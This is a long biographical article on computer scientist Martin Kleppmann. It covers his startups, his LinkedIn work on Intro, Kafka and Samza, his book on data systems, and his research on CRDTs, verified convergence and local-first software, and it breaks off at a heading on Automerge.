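# Martin Kleppmann: his career and work, from startups to distributed-systems research

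## Computer science at Cambridge and two startups, to 2012

Martin Kleppmann is a computer scientist from Germany and an associate professor at the University of Cambridge, where, according to his website, he works on collaboration software and the security of distributed systems. He took his first degree at Cambridge, then worked as a software engineer and entrepreneur from 2007 to 2014, starting two companies, Go Test It and Rapportive. He joined LinkedIn through the sale of Rapportive and worked there on data infrastructure. He left to write *Designing Data-Intensive Applications* (2017), a guide to databases for working engineers, and moved into research at Cambridge, then at the Technical University of Munich, before returning to Cambridge in his present post.

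A distributed system is several computers that work together over a network and must cope with delays and failures. Such systems often keep replicas, copies of the same data on different machines. Formal verification, which Kleppmann took up later as a researcher, means proving mathematically that a program satisfies its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. His degree project was about a man falling down the stairs and was unrelated to these topics.

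### The undergraduate dissertation

Kleppmann submitted his final-year dissertation at Cambridge in May 2006. It describes a program that animates jointed figures by calculating their physics, so that no artist has to pose them frame by frame. The dissertation came top of its year and won the AT&T prize. Cambridge published it as a technical report, *Simulation of colliding constrained rigid bodies*, in 2007.

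A rigid body is an object that never changes shape. Four quantities completely describe its state at any moment: the position of its centre of mass, its orientation, its linear velocity and its angular velocity. Forces change these quantities according to differential equations, which quickly become too hard to solve exactly. Even a simple pendulum is too hard to solve in general, so the program approximates the motion in small time steps. For each step it computes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other. If the estimates nearly agree, the next step can be longer. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the program discards the step and tries a shorter one. This concentrates the computation on moments of sudden change.

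Joints take more work to simulate. Each is represented by a constraint function, a quantity that must stay at zero. For a ball-and-socket joint such as a shoulder, this is the gap between the points on the arm and torso that should meet. The program uses the method of Lagrange multipliers, solving a system of linear equations to find the forces that keep every constraint at zero. Each unknown multiplier determines the strength of one force. Kleppmann also wrote collisions as constraints, so one algorithm could handle a foot striking a step while the joints pull the rest of the body along. He left out friction after reading enough of the literature to decide it was beyond an undergraduate project.

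In *Implementing constrained rigid body simulation* (2008), Kleppmann tested his simulation on pendulums of up to 25 parts, a Newton's cradle, ten cubes dropping onto a table, and a human figure called Alfred who falls down a straight staircase and then a spiral one. He claimed "one or two minor new discoveries" and released part of the code for people who wanted to learn from it, warning that it was neither elegant nor particularly robust.

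### Go Test It

Most of the available information about Kleppmann's startup years comes from his own blog. In its index, *Archive of blog posts*, he asks readers to treat the older entries "with the appropriate scepticism". That is fair advice, but the old posts contain details that his later summaries leave out.

After graduating, he set up Ept Computing, which he first imagined as a usability consultancy but which became a web development business. One of its jobs was Bid for Wine, an online wine auction. *Selenium in real-world projects* (Kleppmann, 2008) describes how he tested that site with Selenium, an open-source tool that drives a web browser from a script. Browsers at the time were badly incompatible, and he had already struggled to make a large JavaScript application work in several versions of Internet Explorer.

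Go Test It was a cloud service for testing websites automatically in a range of browsers. As Kleppmann explained in *Building Go Test It* (2009), a developer recorded a test by using the website normally, clicking and filling in forms. The service then repeated those actions in different browsers and checked that the site responded correctly. Selenium could already do this, but its users had to maintain virtual machines with different operating systems and browsers. Go Test It spared them that work by running the tests on its own machines. Kleppmann announced the service in May 2009 and launched it that October at the Future of Web Apps conference, about seven months after the first line of code.

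Client work paid for much of the development. The only outside investor, Peter Cowley, was also Kleppmann's mentor. Kleppmann hired friends cheaply to help build the product.

Kleppmann's website says that he "co-founded" both of his companies, but his posts from the time describe him as the only founder of Go Test It. In *My first exit* (2009) he wrote of "the founder (that's me)", and a month later, in *How we totally ignored our customers* (2009), he called himself a sole founder and explained how hard it was to be one. Kleppmann's *Projects* lists five other people for Go Test It, including Cowley, the programmer Conrad Irwin, and Sam Stokes, later of Rapportive. He founded the company alone, with help from others, according to the 2009 posts, which are better evidence than the website because one of them gives the lack of a co-founder as part of his excuse for ignoring customers.

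In *Update on Go Test It* (2009), Kleppmann reported many sign-ups and plenty of praise from developers within weeks of the launch. But by the following March, only a small number of customers used the product regularly. Many years later, he attributed this to habit. People who built websites agreed that they should test in every browser, he said, but few took on the work of writing test scripts and fitting them into their team's routine.

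Kleppmann had some warning at the 2008 conference where he presented his work with Selenium. Another attendee told him about HostedQA, a hosted Selenium service from about two years earlier that had apparently vanished. Sauce Labs, a company of the same era, did build a business on the idea, though slowly by Kleppmann's account. At the end of 2009, he blamed himself more than the market. He had sketched the product, approved his own ideas and built it without testing them on a single potential customer. He had been solving a problem of his own, which made him a sample of one. He was also unrepresentative, because he had worked on only two significant commercial web applications and never in the kind of company he hoped to sell to.

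By the time he wrote that, he had sold the business. Red Gate, a Cambridge firm that makes tools for software developers, announced the purchase on 30 November 2009. According to The Next Web's *Go-Test.it* (2009), Red Gate had shut down a similar service of its own in 2007. Kleppmann called the sale a small one that was "certainly not making me rich", but wrote that Cowley got back more than 15 times his money in two and a half years. Kleppmann was to stay for at least ten months and hand the product over. He began interviewing customers in earnest, and in *Learning about our customers* (February 2010) he described the previous two months as "an incredible experience".

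Five weeks later he announced that Go Test It was closing. Another product of his had taken off, he could not work full-time on both, and Go Test It could not yet manage without him. As Kleppmann recounted in *Hey, what happened just then?* (2010), he and Red Gate's directors agreed to wind it down and found alternatives for the remaining customers. The sale had included a vesting schedule, under which he earned the purchase money in stages by staying on. Because he left early, most of the money went back to Red Gate. His website lists the company as "acquired", which is true, but Red Gate had the product for only about four months. Cowley's figure of a fifteenfold return dates from before the closure, and Kleppmann did not revisit it in his account.

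### Rapportive

The product that displaced Go Test It began as a PhD proposal. In March 2009, unsure whether Go Test It would come to anything, Kleppmann applied to do a doctorate at Cambridge. In *Doing a PhD*, Kleppmann (2009) proposed to gather the public traces that people leave across the web, such as blogs, tweets and LinkedIn profiles, and make them useful. Software would first identify which information belonged to the same person, despite variant spellings and pseudonyms, without merging two people who shared a name. It would then map how those people were connected to each other and to the topics they discussed.

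He got the place and the funding, moved back into college, and withdrew a week after starting. He said publicly at the time that Go Test It was doing too well to run part-time. A few months later he gave a less flattering account, saying that he had made the topic up ad hoc, added machine learning to make it sound academic, and intended to turn it into a startup all along. But the original post included a proposed supervisor and a survey of relevant work at Cambridge, so he was probably serious about the research too.

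He had talked the idea over with Rahul Vohra and Sam Stokes, friends who were running their own startup in the same shared office in Cambridge. Cowley, in *Martin Kleppmann*, the page for a podcast interview, says the office was inside Red Gate. In January 2010 Vohra designed and began coding an interface, and Stokes built the server side. Kleppmann was to stay at Go Test It until October and pay the other two out of his earnings from the sale.

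They built a browser extension that added a panel beside each open email in Gmail, showing the sender's photograph, job details from LinkedIn, recent tweets and links to other profiles. In *My FounderLY interview* (2011), Kleppmann gave the two ideas behind it. The first was that contact records go out of date when people have to type them in, so software should fill them in from what is already on the web. The second was that this information should appear in the tool people already have open all day, which for most of them was email.

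Rapportive launched by accident. The founders had put up a single page, with some pictures and an install button, to show to investors. They had not publicised the address, and they had not written a privacy policy because they expected only a handful of visitors. A friend mentioned the page in a tweet to a writer at The Next Web, a technology news site, who wrote about it at once. Other sites followed, and within a day more than 10,000 people had signed up. Kleppmann had never worked on anything with more than a couple of hundred users. He later gave two reasons for the press's enthusiasm. Journalists get a lot of email from strangers and have to judge quickly whether they are reliable, which the extension helped them do. Bloggers were also so active on social media that Rapportive had unusually good data about them.

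From June to August 2010 the three founders took part in Y Combinator, a California programme that gives young companies a little money and a lot of advice in return for equity. They did not much need the $20,000 it offered, because investors were already contacting them. Kleppmann (2011), in *What's so special about Y Combinator?*, valued the introductions and the reputation more, especially for newcomers to Silicon Valley, and argued that giving up a few per cent of a company is a small sacrifice if it really improves the odds of success. He wrote this as a satisfied participant, before his company was sold. The founders also raised a seed round, the first substantial outside investment in a startup, and raised the last part of it through AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors. Adweek's *LinkedIn Acquires Rapportive, Becomes Google+ For Business* gives the total as $1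 million and names Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, among the investors.

That summer, other companies in the programme demonstrated new features every week, while Kleppmann wrote in *Having a launched product is hard* (2010) that his team's product development had almost stalled for months. The founders were answering support email, raising money, interviewing candidates, applying for US visas and trying to keep the servers from failing as the number of users grew. Much of the lost time went into redesigning the database, which users could not see. New features began to appear again only towards the end of the year.

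In *Six things I wish we had known about scaling*, Kleppmann (2014) drew lessons from Rapportive and the LinkedIn product that came after it. Adding application servers is easy, but each one opens more connections to the database, and PostgreSQL, an open-source database, runs a separate process for every connection and can handle a few hundred at most. Replicas can take some of the load. One machine, the leader, accepts every change and passes it on to the replicas, which answer queries that only read data. If the leader fails, a replica can take its place. But somebody has to set up the replicas, monitor them and, with PostgreSQL at the time, switch over by hand after a failure. Replicas also run slightly behind the leader, so a user who has just saved something may not see it unless the software sends that query to the leader. Changing the structure of the data could require a migration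 job that worked through it in chunks over a whole weekend. Kleppmann wrote that none of these lessons was obscure, but the team hadn't known where to look.

Rapportive also raised privacy concerns. Before the launch, Kleppmann himself had wondered whether people would be "really freaked out" to see how much the web held about them. In the 2011 interview, he said that anyone could find the same information with a search engine and that Rapportive only automated the search. He said the company showed only what people wanted to be public, and that when somebody complained, the founders explained what they were doing and fixed any problem, and the complaint went away.

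The weak point of this reply is the step that Rapportive removed. Kleppmann had argued in his PhD proposal that the scattered pieces of a person's identity "don't mean much" until someone puts them together, and that doing so by hand was slow. If assembling the pieces makes them valuable, it also changes the position of the person they describe, who may have been content for each piece to be public on its own site. That person was the sender of the email and might never have heard of Rapportive, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of consent. In the proposal, Kleppmann had made the ethics of such data-gathering, and the protection of individual rights, part of the research. The startup dealt with these issues case by case, and Kleppmann's is the only account of how well that went.

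By August 2011 Rapportive had hundreds of thousands of users but no working source of revenue. On 22 February 2012 it announced that LinkedIn, already a partner, had bought it. The Next Web's *Linkedin officially acquires Rapportive, but will continue supporting Gmail contact plugin* (2012) quotes Vohra, the chief executive, on the "great overlap between our visions". Kleppmann has since said that the company was running out of money, that its growth was respectable but not enough to attract a large investment, and that the founders could not cut their own salaries without breaking the terms of their visas. By his account, they had to sell or shut down, and selling was the least bad choice. Neither company disclosed the price, which Adweek gave as "a reported $15 million". Kleppmann has said only that the company had five people, that the sums were not vast, and that he was happy with how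 it turned out.

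## LinkedIn and the book on data systems

### LinkedIn Intro

Rapportive's users often asked for a phone version, and LinkedIn released one, LinkedIn Intro, in October 2013. It showed the sender's LinkedIn profile inside the iPhone's own mail app. Apple gave other companies no way to add features to that app, so Intro changed the messages instead, as Kleppmann (2013) explained in *LinkedIn Intro*.

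An iPhone normally fetches email straight from the provider's server using IMAP, a standard protocol. With Intro, the phone connected instead to LinkedIn's proxy server, which forwarded each request to Gmail or Yahoo and passed the reply back. The proxy inserted a "top bar" with information about the sender at the start of each message. The provider's copy did not change, so the bar did not appear when the user opened the same email on a laptop.

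Tapping the bar opened the full profile. This was harder to build because mail apps ignore JavaScript, the usual language for interactive web pages. But the iPhone's mail app did support CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance. CSS can reveal a hidden menu when a mouse pointer hovers over a link, and on the iPhone a tap could have the same effect. So the team hid the full profile in each message and used CSS to show it when the user tapped the bar.

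The button for connecting with the sender could also become outdated. The phone downloaded each message only once, so the button would still appear after the user had connected with the sender. The team therefore put the button in a tiny embedded web page that the phone reloaded each time the user opened the message. They placed an identical-looking button underneath in case the phone was offline.

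To install all this, the user typed an email address and password and tapped "ok" a few times. LinkedIn then sent the phone a configuration profile, a file of settings that companies often use to set up employees' iPhones. Gmail users could authorise the connection without giving LinkedIn their password.

Security specialists objected almost at once. *LinkedIn 'Intro'duces Insecurity* (2013), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, likened the design to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which a third party can read or alter whatever passes between two computers. All of a user's email, sent and received, now went through LinkedIn, so people might lose the legal protection of their correspondence with a lawyer. Altering messages would also break cryptographic signatures, which prove that an email hasn't changed since its author signed it. Bishop Fox added that LinkedIn had leaked about 6.5 million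 usernames and poorly protected passwords the year before, and that a configuration profile can do much more than set up an email account, including wiping the phone.

Cory Scott, a security manager, replied for LinkedIn, and The Register's *Email-sniffing Linkedin Intro NOT security threat, insists biz network* (2013) quotes him at length. He said that an outside firm had reviewed the most sensitive code, that Intro encrypted every connection, and that it never stored the contents of emails unencrypted and deleted them once the user had retrieved them. Bishop Fox then examined Intro more closely and conceded some points in *An Introspection On Intro Security*. The profile installed only a certificate, a shortcut and a mail account, and the connections did require encryption. Two servers still accepted an obsolete, insecure form of encryption, which LinkedIn disabled within four hours of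 hearing about the problem.

This exchange did not resolve the main objection. Encryption protected the email on its way to and from the proxy, but the proxy had to decrypt the traffic to insert the bar. Users therefore had to trust LinkedIn with their whole mailbox in return for what Gene Meltser of the security firm Neohapsis, speaking to The Register, called "a marginal convenience feature at best".

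On 7 February 2014 LinkedIn announced that it would close Intro a month later, less than five months after launching it. According to TNW's *LinkedIn will close Intro, a way to view LinkedIn profiles* (2014), the company said it needed to concentrate on fewer things. It did not say whether the criticism played a part. Later that year, the speaker biography for Kleppmann's *Turning the database inside out with Apache Samza* described him as the inventor of the "infamous" email proxy.

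### Kafka and Samza

Kleppmann's other work at LinkedIn had a longer influence on him. A large website keeps the same information in several forms, such as a main database, a search index and a cache of ready-made pages, and a change to one has to reach the others. LinkedIn handled this with logs. A log is an ordered record of events that changes only when new entries are added to the end. Apache Kafka, which began at LinkedIn, stores and delivers logs across many machines. Apache Samza, also developed there, is a framework for stream processing, which means processing events as they arrive instead of in periodic batches. It commonly reads from Kafka and writes its results back.

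Jay Kreps, Jun Rao and Neha Narkhede created Kafka in 2010, according to BigDATAwire's *LinkedIn Introduces Northguard, Its Replacement for Kafka* (2025). Kleppmann arrived at LinkedIn two years later. His slides for *Samza at LinkedIn* (Kleppmann, 2014) list him as a committer on Samza and on Avro, a format for encoding data. A committer is a contributor with permission to change a project's code directly.

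Suppose a LinkedIn member called Ana changes her job title from "analyst" to "engineer". The website appends this event to a log, and Kafka gives it the next position, say 5,001. Two programs read the log. One maintains the search index, so it moves Ana from the list of analysts to the list of engineers. The other maintains the cache, so it replaces the stored copy of her profile page. Each program processes the events in order at its own pace and regularly saves the position it has reached. If the cache program has only reached event 4,950, visitors will see Ana's old title until it gets to event 5,001, but this doesn't delay updates to the search index.

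Now the index program crashes just after processing event 5,001, having last saved its position at 4,990. When it restarts, it continues from 4,991 and processes eleven events a second time. This does no harm, because setting Ana's title to "engineer" twice has the same result as setting it once. A program that counted title changes would need protection against counting those eleven events twice. If the crash destroys the index, the program can rebuild it from the start of the log. To save space, Kafka can discard older events about an item and keep the latest, which is enough to rebuild an index of current job titles.

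Kafka also divides a large log into partitions and spreads them over several machines. It preserves the order of events only within a partition, so programmers normally send all events about one member to the same partition. Otherwise a program might read two changes to Ana's title in the wrong order and keep the older title.

Some programs need to remember earlier events. One of Kleppmann's examples in the slides matches clicks on advertisements with earlier views, to calculate what share of views led to a click. The program has to keep each view until the click arrives, possibly some time later. It could keep the views in a separate database, but he put the speed of a Samza job at 100,000 to 500,000 messages per second on each machine, compared with perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 database queries per second. Samza therefore kept this data on the machine that did the processing and copied every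 change to a Kafka log. If the machine failed, another could replay the log and take over.

In May 2014 LinkedIn ran Kafka on more than 350 machines, which took in 278 billion messages a day, with peaks of 4.4 million a second. About 49 terabytes went in and 176 came out each day, so each piece of data left the system between three and four times on average, as one would expect when several programs read the same logs.

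### Turning the database inside-out

Kleppmann drew a general argument from this work in a 2014 conference talk. The published text, *Turning the database inside-out with Apache Samza* (Kleppmann, 2015), compares a database to a global variable, which any part of a program can change at any time. Programmers learned long ago to avoid global variables because they cause confusing errors, yet all the servers behind a typical website read and overwrite the same database.

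He began with what databases already do. When a customer changes the quantity of an item in a shopping cart from 1 to 3, the leader overwrites the old number. But in one common method of replication, it also sends the replicas a record that the customer changed the quantity from 1 to 3. That record remains true even if the customer empties the cart a minute later. A database that replicates this way already produces a log of facts but doesn't expose it to users.

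A database computes an index, such as a list of the carts that contain each product, from the main table and updates it automatically. A cache also holds data computed from the database, but programmers usually write the code that updates it, and Kleppmann called the result "a complete mess". Two processes that change the same item at once may update the database in one order and the cache in the other, so the two no longer match. If a restart empties the cache, every request goes to the database at the same time and may overload it. Some databases offer a better kind of cache called a materialised view, which is a stored query result that the database keeps current. However, maintaining it adds to the database's work, which a cache is meant to reduce.

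Kleppmann proposed to expose the hidden log and build everything else around it. An application would write data only by appending events to Kafka. Samza jobs would read the events and maintain as many views as the application needed, each suited to a particular kind of read. Because every view would apply the changes in the same order, they would all end up consistent with one another. To present the data in a new way, a programmer could start a job at the beginning of the log, let it build a second view beside the first, and gradually move users over.

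He also favored logs because they preserve history that an ordinary database overwrites, such as an item somebody put in a cart and then took out, and let programmers trace and undo the damage from a bug. Servers could also send each change to users' screens as it happened. He did not present the individual ideas as new, and named several older systems that also stored data as unchanging facts. He wanted to keep ordinary queries, because analysts still need them to explore data when they don't know in advance what they will ask.

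The design makes it harder to check a change before accepting it. If two people request the same username at the same moment, an ordinary database can accept one request and refuse the other. A log accepts both, and the conflict appears only when a job reads them. Checking a view first doesn't reliably prevent this, because the view may be slightly behind the log. Kleppmann noted in parentheses that writes could still go through a leader if they had to meet certain conditions. That works, but it brings back a central check that the design otherwise avoids. The alternative is to make both people wait until a job has read the log and decided who gets the username.

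Samza has not become the general tool that he hoped for. Its last listed release dates from January 2023. In July 2025 the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts both Samza and Kafka, considered a motion to end the project for inactivity but set the motion aside, according to the board minutes in the foundation's *Samza* (2026). Samza's maintainers reported its status as "Dormant" in January and April 2026, but added that it still ran critical work at LinkedIn and other companies. In December 2026 it was not in Apache Attic's *Retired Projects*, the foundation's list of discontinued software. LinkedIn has meanwhile moved some of its processing to Apache Flink, a competing framework. In *Scaling Streaming Computation at LinkedIn*, LinkedIn engineer Weiqing Yang reported hardware savings of over 80 per cent from a move that replaced Samza and a separate database.

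Kafka is still under active development. In May, the Apache Kafka (2026) project announced version 4.3, with more than 600 sets of changes since the previous version. But LinkedIn, which invented Kafka, has outgrown it. By June 2025 the company was handling more than 32 trillion records a day, over a hundred times the 2014 figure, and its engineers found Kafka increasingly difficult to scale and operate. BigDATAwire reported that they had begun replacing it with their own system, Northguard, and had moved thousands of logs across, with several hundred thousand to go. Northguard also stores data in logs, the idea that Kleppmann took from Kafka.

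### *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*

Kleppmann left LinkedIn in 2014 to write a book for the technical publisher O'Reilly. That November, he wrote in his slides for *Kafka and Samza* (Kleppmann, 2014) that he expected it to appear in 2015. He worked on it full-time for a year without income, then part-time after returning to Cambridge as a researcher. O'Reilly sold unedited chapters as he finished them and published the complete 614-page book in March 2017.

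*Designing Data-Intensive Applications* collects the kind of lessons that the Rapportive team had needed. In the book's description, Kleppmann (2017) promised principles that stay the same while software changes, and a comparison of the pros and cons of different technologies.

The book has three parts. The first covers questions that arise even on a single machine, such as how to organise data, how a database finds it on disk, and how to encode it so that old and new versions of a program can both read it. The second covers data spread over several machines. It explains replicas, partitions and transactions, the many things that can go wrong, and how the machines can still agree. The third covers derived data, which a program computes from other data. It explains batch and stream processing, and its last chapter develops the argument of the 2014 talk.

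An example from the opening chapter illustrates the method. In 2012, Twitter users posted about 4,600 messages a second and opened their home timelines, which show recent posts from everyone they follow, about 300,000 times a second. Twitter could store each post once and assemble a timeline whenever a user asked for it, which takes little work when someone posts but much more when someone reads. Or it could keep a finished timeline for every user and copy each new post into the timelines of all the poster's followers. Reading then takes little work, but with about 75 followers per post on average, 4,600 posts become 345,000 writes a second.

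Twitter started with the first design and switched to the second because people read far more often than they post. But the average of 75 was misleading, because some accounts had over 30 million followers, and a single post from one of them meant over 30 million writes. Twitter then moved towards a mixture, copying most people's posts in advance but fetching those of celebrities when a reader opened the timeline. Kleppmann argues that the better design depends on numbers an engineer has to find out. In this case, the spread of followers across accounts mattered as much as the total number of posts.

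Kleppmann thought the subject was "a bit niche" and hoped to sell 10,000 copies over the book's lifetime. In *Writing a book*, he reported that it had sold 108,079 by mid-2020: 68,763 in print, 33,420 as ebooks and 5,896 in translation. In the previous year it had been O'Reilly's second-best-selling title, after a book on machine learning. He credited some of its success to advertising it in every one of the almost 50 talks he had given at major conferences.

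He put his royalties at $477,916 before tax, though the separate items in his list add up to about $6,000 more. By his estimate, the book took the equivalent of 2.5 years of full-time work, spread over four years, so he earned roughly $190,000 per year of full-time work. He reckoned this was about what he would have earned over the same time as a software engineer in Silicon Valley. But he could not have known that when he gave up his salary, and he advised other authors to expect to earn close to nothing.

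He also tried to estimate the book's value to its readers. If one buyer in ten applied it to a real system and so avoided a mistake that would have taken a month to fix, the book had saved 833 years of engineering work, worth about $80 million. He considered both guesses conservative, but he had no data on how many readers had changed a design because of the book or how much work the change had saved them.

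Kleppmann compared the effort of writing the first edition to building and selling a startup, and it put him off starting another book for some time. The second edition, written with Chris Riccomini, came out in March 2026 and is 670 pages long. The description of the first edition listed stream processors, batch processors and message brokers among the tools readers had to choose from. In *Designing Data-Intensive Applications, 2nd Edition*, Kleppmann and Riccomini (2026) instead list data warehouses, data lakes and cloud services, and set out to explain how the major cloud services achieve scale and cope with faults. Many companies that once ran their own databases now rent them from a cloud provider, and their engineers have to judge systems whose internals they cannot inspect.

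## Research at Cambridge and Munich: local-first software and Automerge

Kleppmann returned to Cambridge in October 2015, part-time at first because he was still finishing the book. The university's Computer Laboratory hired him as a postdoc, although he lacked the doctorate that such a research post normally requires. It accepted his years in industry as "equivalent to a PhD", to which Kleppmann (2015) added "whatever that means" in *My year 2015 in review*. He took a large pay cut. Kleppmann (2019) explained in *Figuring out the future of distributed data systems (interview)* that a company needs something to sell fairly soon, while a university left him free to work on ideas that might have no commercial use for ten years.

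Kleppmann earned his PhD from Cambridge in 2018, while already working there as a researcher. Nine years earlier, he had dropped out of his first doctorate within a week. Boeing funded his first four years as a researcher at Cambridge. From October 2019, two charities, the Leverhulme Trust and the Isaac Newton Trust, paid his salary through three-year fellowships. In *Research update for 2019*, Kleppmann (2019) wrote that he valued the charities' funding because it let him publish all his papers and code openly, but that he did not know what would come after it.

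In October 2022 he moved to the Technical University of Munich with a grant large enough to pay two PhD students and a postdoc for several years. The grant required him to work at a German university, so he lost it when he took a permanent post at Cambridge in January 2024. He also raises money through the crowdfunding site Patreon and spends it on his research collaborators.

### Encrypted collaboration

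His first project at Cambridge was TRVE DATA, pronounced "true data", with Alastair Beresford, Diana Vasile and Stephan Kollmann. Most cloud services encrypt data on its way to their servers, but the servers decrypt it to process it, so anyone with access to them, such as a dishonest employee or a hacker, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices can decrypt the data. WhatsApp and Signal already did this for messages, and in *Announcing TRVE DATA*, Kleppmann (2016) wanted to make it just as normal for documents, spreadsheets and calendars. A BBC journalist had told him that the BBC banned its staff from using Google Docs, but that they used it anyway because it was so convenient.

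This was nearly the opposite of LinkedIn Intro, which needed a server to decrypt people's email. It also ruled out the usual way of building an editor like Google Docs, where one server sets the order of everyone's edits. Secure messaging protocols often deliver messages to different people in different orders. The devices could vote on a single order, but then a majority would have to be online, and phones and laptops often aren't. The group needed a method that would produce the same document on every device, whatever order the edits arrived in.

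The project's early prototype still relayed messages through a cloud server, and Kleppmann acknowledged that, despite the encryption, the server could see who was working with whom. That alone can be sensitive if one of them is a doctor or a lawyer. Kollmann was investigating whether devices could exchange messages without the server, for example over the anonymity network Tor.

### How two replicas reach the same state

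A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies end up the same even when people edit them independently. Researchers already had CRDTs for lists and for maps, which store values under labels such as "title". In *A Conflict-Free Replicated JSON Datatype*, Kleppmann and Beresford (2016) combined them so that lists and maps could be nested inside each other to any depth. JSON, a common data format, has this structure and can represent most of what an ordinary application needs to save.

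Suppose Beth and Carl share a shopping list. Each change to it is an operation with a unique identifier, made of a counter and the replica's name. Beth added eggs in operation 1B and milk in operation 2B. Both replicas have these items when Beth and Carl go offline.

- Beth adds ham after the eggs. Her replica adds one to the highest counter it has seen and records operation 3B, "insert ham after 1B".
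- Carl deletes the milk. His replica records operation 3C, "delete 2B".
- Carl then adds flour after the eggs, which becomes operation 4C, "insert flour after 1B".

Beth now sees eggs, ham and milk, while Carl sees eggs and flour. When they reconnect, their replicas exchange operations. Carl's deletion refers to the milk by its identifier. If it had referred to "the second item", Beth's replica would have deleted the ham.

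The ham and the flour both belong immediately after the eggs, so the algorithm puts the item with the higher counter first and breaks ties by comparing the replicas' names. Beth's replica inserts the flour (4C) between the eggs and the ham (3B). Carl's replica, which already has the flour, skips past it before inserting the ham. Both lists now read eggs, flour, ham.

The network can delay messages, reorder them or deliver them twice. Each operation therefore carries a record of the operations its replica had already applied, and other replicas wait to apply it until they have applied those too. They ignore any operation whose identifier they have already processed. The milk remains in the data as a hidden marker, because someone still offline may have inserted an item after it.

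If Beth renames the list "Saturday" while Carl renames it "Party", there is no sensible way to merge the two names. Many systems keep whichever change counts as the latest and discard the other, which loses somebody's work. Kleppmann and Beresford keep both names on both replicas, so the replicas still agree, and let the application or its user choose between them.

Keeping everybody's changes can also produce odd results. In one of the paper's examples, one person deletes an item from a to-do list while another marks it as done. The merge brings the item back with a tick but no title. Kleppmann and Beresford conceded that it might be better to discard one of the changes here, and left the problem to future work.

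CRDTs and logs share a harder limit with rules that apply to all the data at once, such as unique usernames. If two people claim the same name while offline, a CRDT cannot cancel one of the claims later, because it never rejects an operation that one replica has already performed. Some older systems treated offline changes as provisional and could cancel them, but then every application had to handle cancellations. Kleppmann has not claimed to remove this limit. In the 2019 interview he accepted that a currency like Bitcoin needs its whole network to agree on which payments have happened, or people could spend the same coin twice, but he replied that many applications have no such rule. A shared document or drawing doesn't, though an application that also sells tickets would still need a central check for the sales.

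### Proving that the replicas converge

Kleppmann and Beresford proved by hand that their algorithm makes all replicas converge, or reach the same state. Such proofs had a poor record. Kleppmann said that many earlier algorithms were "simply wrong" because, in rare cases, their replicas never converged. Tests easily miss these cases, since even a few edits can reach several replicas in a huge number of orders. Some of the faulty algorithms even had machine-checked proofs, but a proof holds only if its assumptions do, including those about how messages arrive.

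Kleppmann and Beresford therefore joined Dominic Mulligan and Victor Gomes, also at Cambridge, to convert the written proof into one that a computer could check. They began this work in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program for writing and mechanically checking proofs), according to an update from TRVE Data. In October 2017 the four published *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems*. Strong eventual consistency is the guarantee that any two replicas that have received the same operations are in the same state.

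They included the network in their Isabelle model, so the proof had to hold however the network delayed or reordered messages. They then proved a general theorem that replicas converge if any two operations that happen independently have the same combined effect in either order. To verify a particular CRDT, they only had to show that its operations meet this condition. They did so for a counter, a set, and the Replicated Growable Array, a list algorithm for text editing that the JSON datatype uses as the basis for its insertions. According to Kleppmann's list of publications, the paper and the accompanying proof files each won an award.

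The 2017 proof did not cover lists and maps nested inside one another. *OpSets* (Kleppmann, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to data types that programmers can combine, including maps, lists and trees. The work was slow, and one of their own algorithms needed more than 800 lines of proof for about 60 lines of definitions. Kleppmann returned to the effort such proofs require when he wrote about AI. He thought it worthwhile partly because trying to formalise an algorithm helped the researchers understand it better. The proofs cover only the algorithms, so a programmer can still make a mistake when implementing one in a product.

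Convergence also doesn't guarantee a sensible document. Suppose Beth types "milk" and Carl types "eggs" at the same place while both are offline. Some algorithms give each new character a position somewhere between its neighbours' positions. Beth's and Carl's letters then take positions from the same range, and both replicas may converge on "meiglgks".

Kleppmann, Gomes, Mulligan and Beresford published a paper on this interleaving problem in 2019. Kleppmann then worked on a remedy with Matthew Weidner, one of his former master's students. He wrote in *2023 year in review* (Kleppmann, 2024) that their paper "shows how to solve this problem". It appeared in November 2025 under a more modest title, *The Art of the Fugue: Minimizing Interleaving in Collaborative Text Editing*. An algorithm that kept both words whole would still give only "milkeggs" or "eggsmilk", and somebody would have to decide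 what the sentence should say.

### Local-first software

While he was working on these algorithms, Kleppmann also collaborated with Ink & Switch, an independent research lab that builds experimental software. *Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019), their best-known joint essay, argued that cloud applications had made collaboration easy but taken away people's ownership of their work. In Google Docs, for example, the copy on the server is the authoritative one. If the service shuts down, users may be able to export their data, but they usually can't keep running the software.

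The essay mentions a blog documenting products that closed after another company bought them. Kleppmann had experienced this himself with Go Test It.

Local-first software keeps the main copy of a user's data on the user's own devices and still allows collaboration. Servers may hold further copies, but the software does not depend on them. The essay sets out seven ideals:

1. The software responds at once, without waiting for a server.
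2. People can reach their work from all their devices.
3. They can read and edit it without an internet connection.
4. Several people can work on it together as easily as in the best cloud applications.
5. It remains usable after the company that made the software has gone.
6. It is private, because any server that stores a copy holds only encrypted data.
7. Its owner controls it, and no company can lock the owner out.

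No existing tool met all seven ideals. By the authors' scoring, email attachments fully met four, as did Git with GitHub, which programmers use to share and track changes to code. Dropbox fully met three and Google Docs two. CouchDB, a database whose replicas can accept changes independently, fully met only one, although the authors liked its philosophy. It left application programmers to write the code for resolving conflicts, which was difficult to get right. Kleppmann and colleagues chose the ideals and awarded the marks themselves, so the scores mostly reflect what they wanted from software. Someone who cares most about never having to make a backup might reverse the ranking. The authors accepted that ownership brings such chores, and thought that people with a thesis or raw film footage to protect would take them on.

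Ink & Switch tested the idea by building three prototypes with CRDTs: Trellis, a board for organising tasks; Pixelpusher, a drawing program; and PushPin, a canvas for text and images. The five developers used them regularly, and about ten other people tried them. Working offline and merging later went well, and conflicts were rarer than the team had feared. The software tracked changes in fine detail, so two people could alter different parts of the same card without a conflict. People also tended to agree in advance who would work on what. The team described this evaluation as exploratory. A small team that talks every day is probably the easiest case, so the results are weak evidence of how often conflicts would arise among hundreds of strangers.

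Sending the changes between computers was much less reliable. Home and office routers often blocked direct connections. If a user shared a document and closed the laptop before the recipient had fetched it, the recipient couldn't get it until both were online at the same time. Kleppmann and his colleagues proposed a "cloud peer", a server that stores a copy and passes it on when the other person comes online. This reintroduces a server, but users could replace it without losing their work.

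### Automerge

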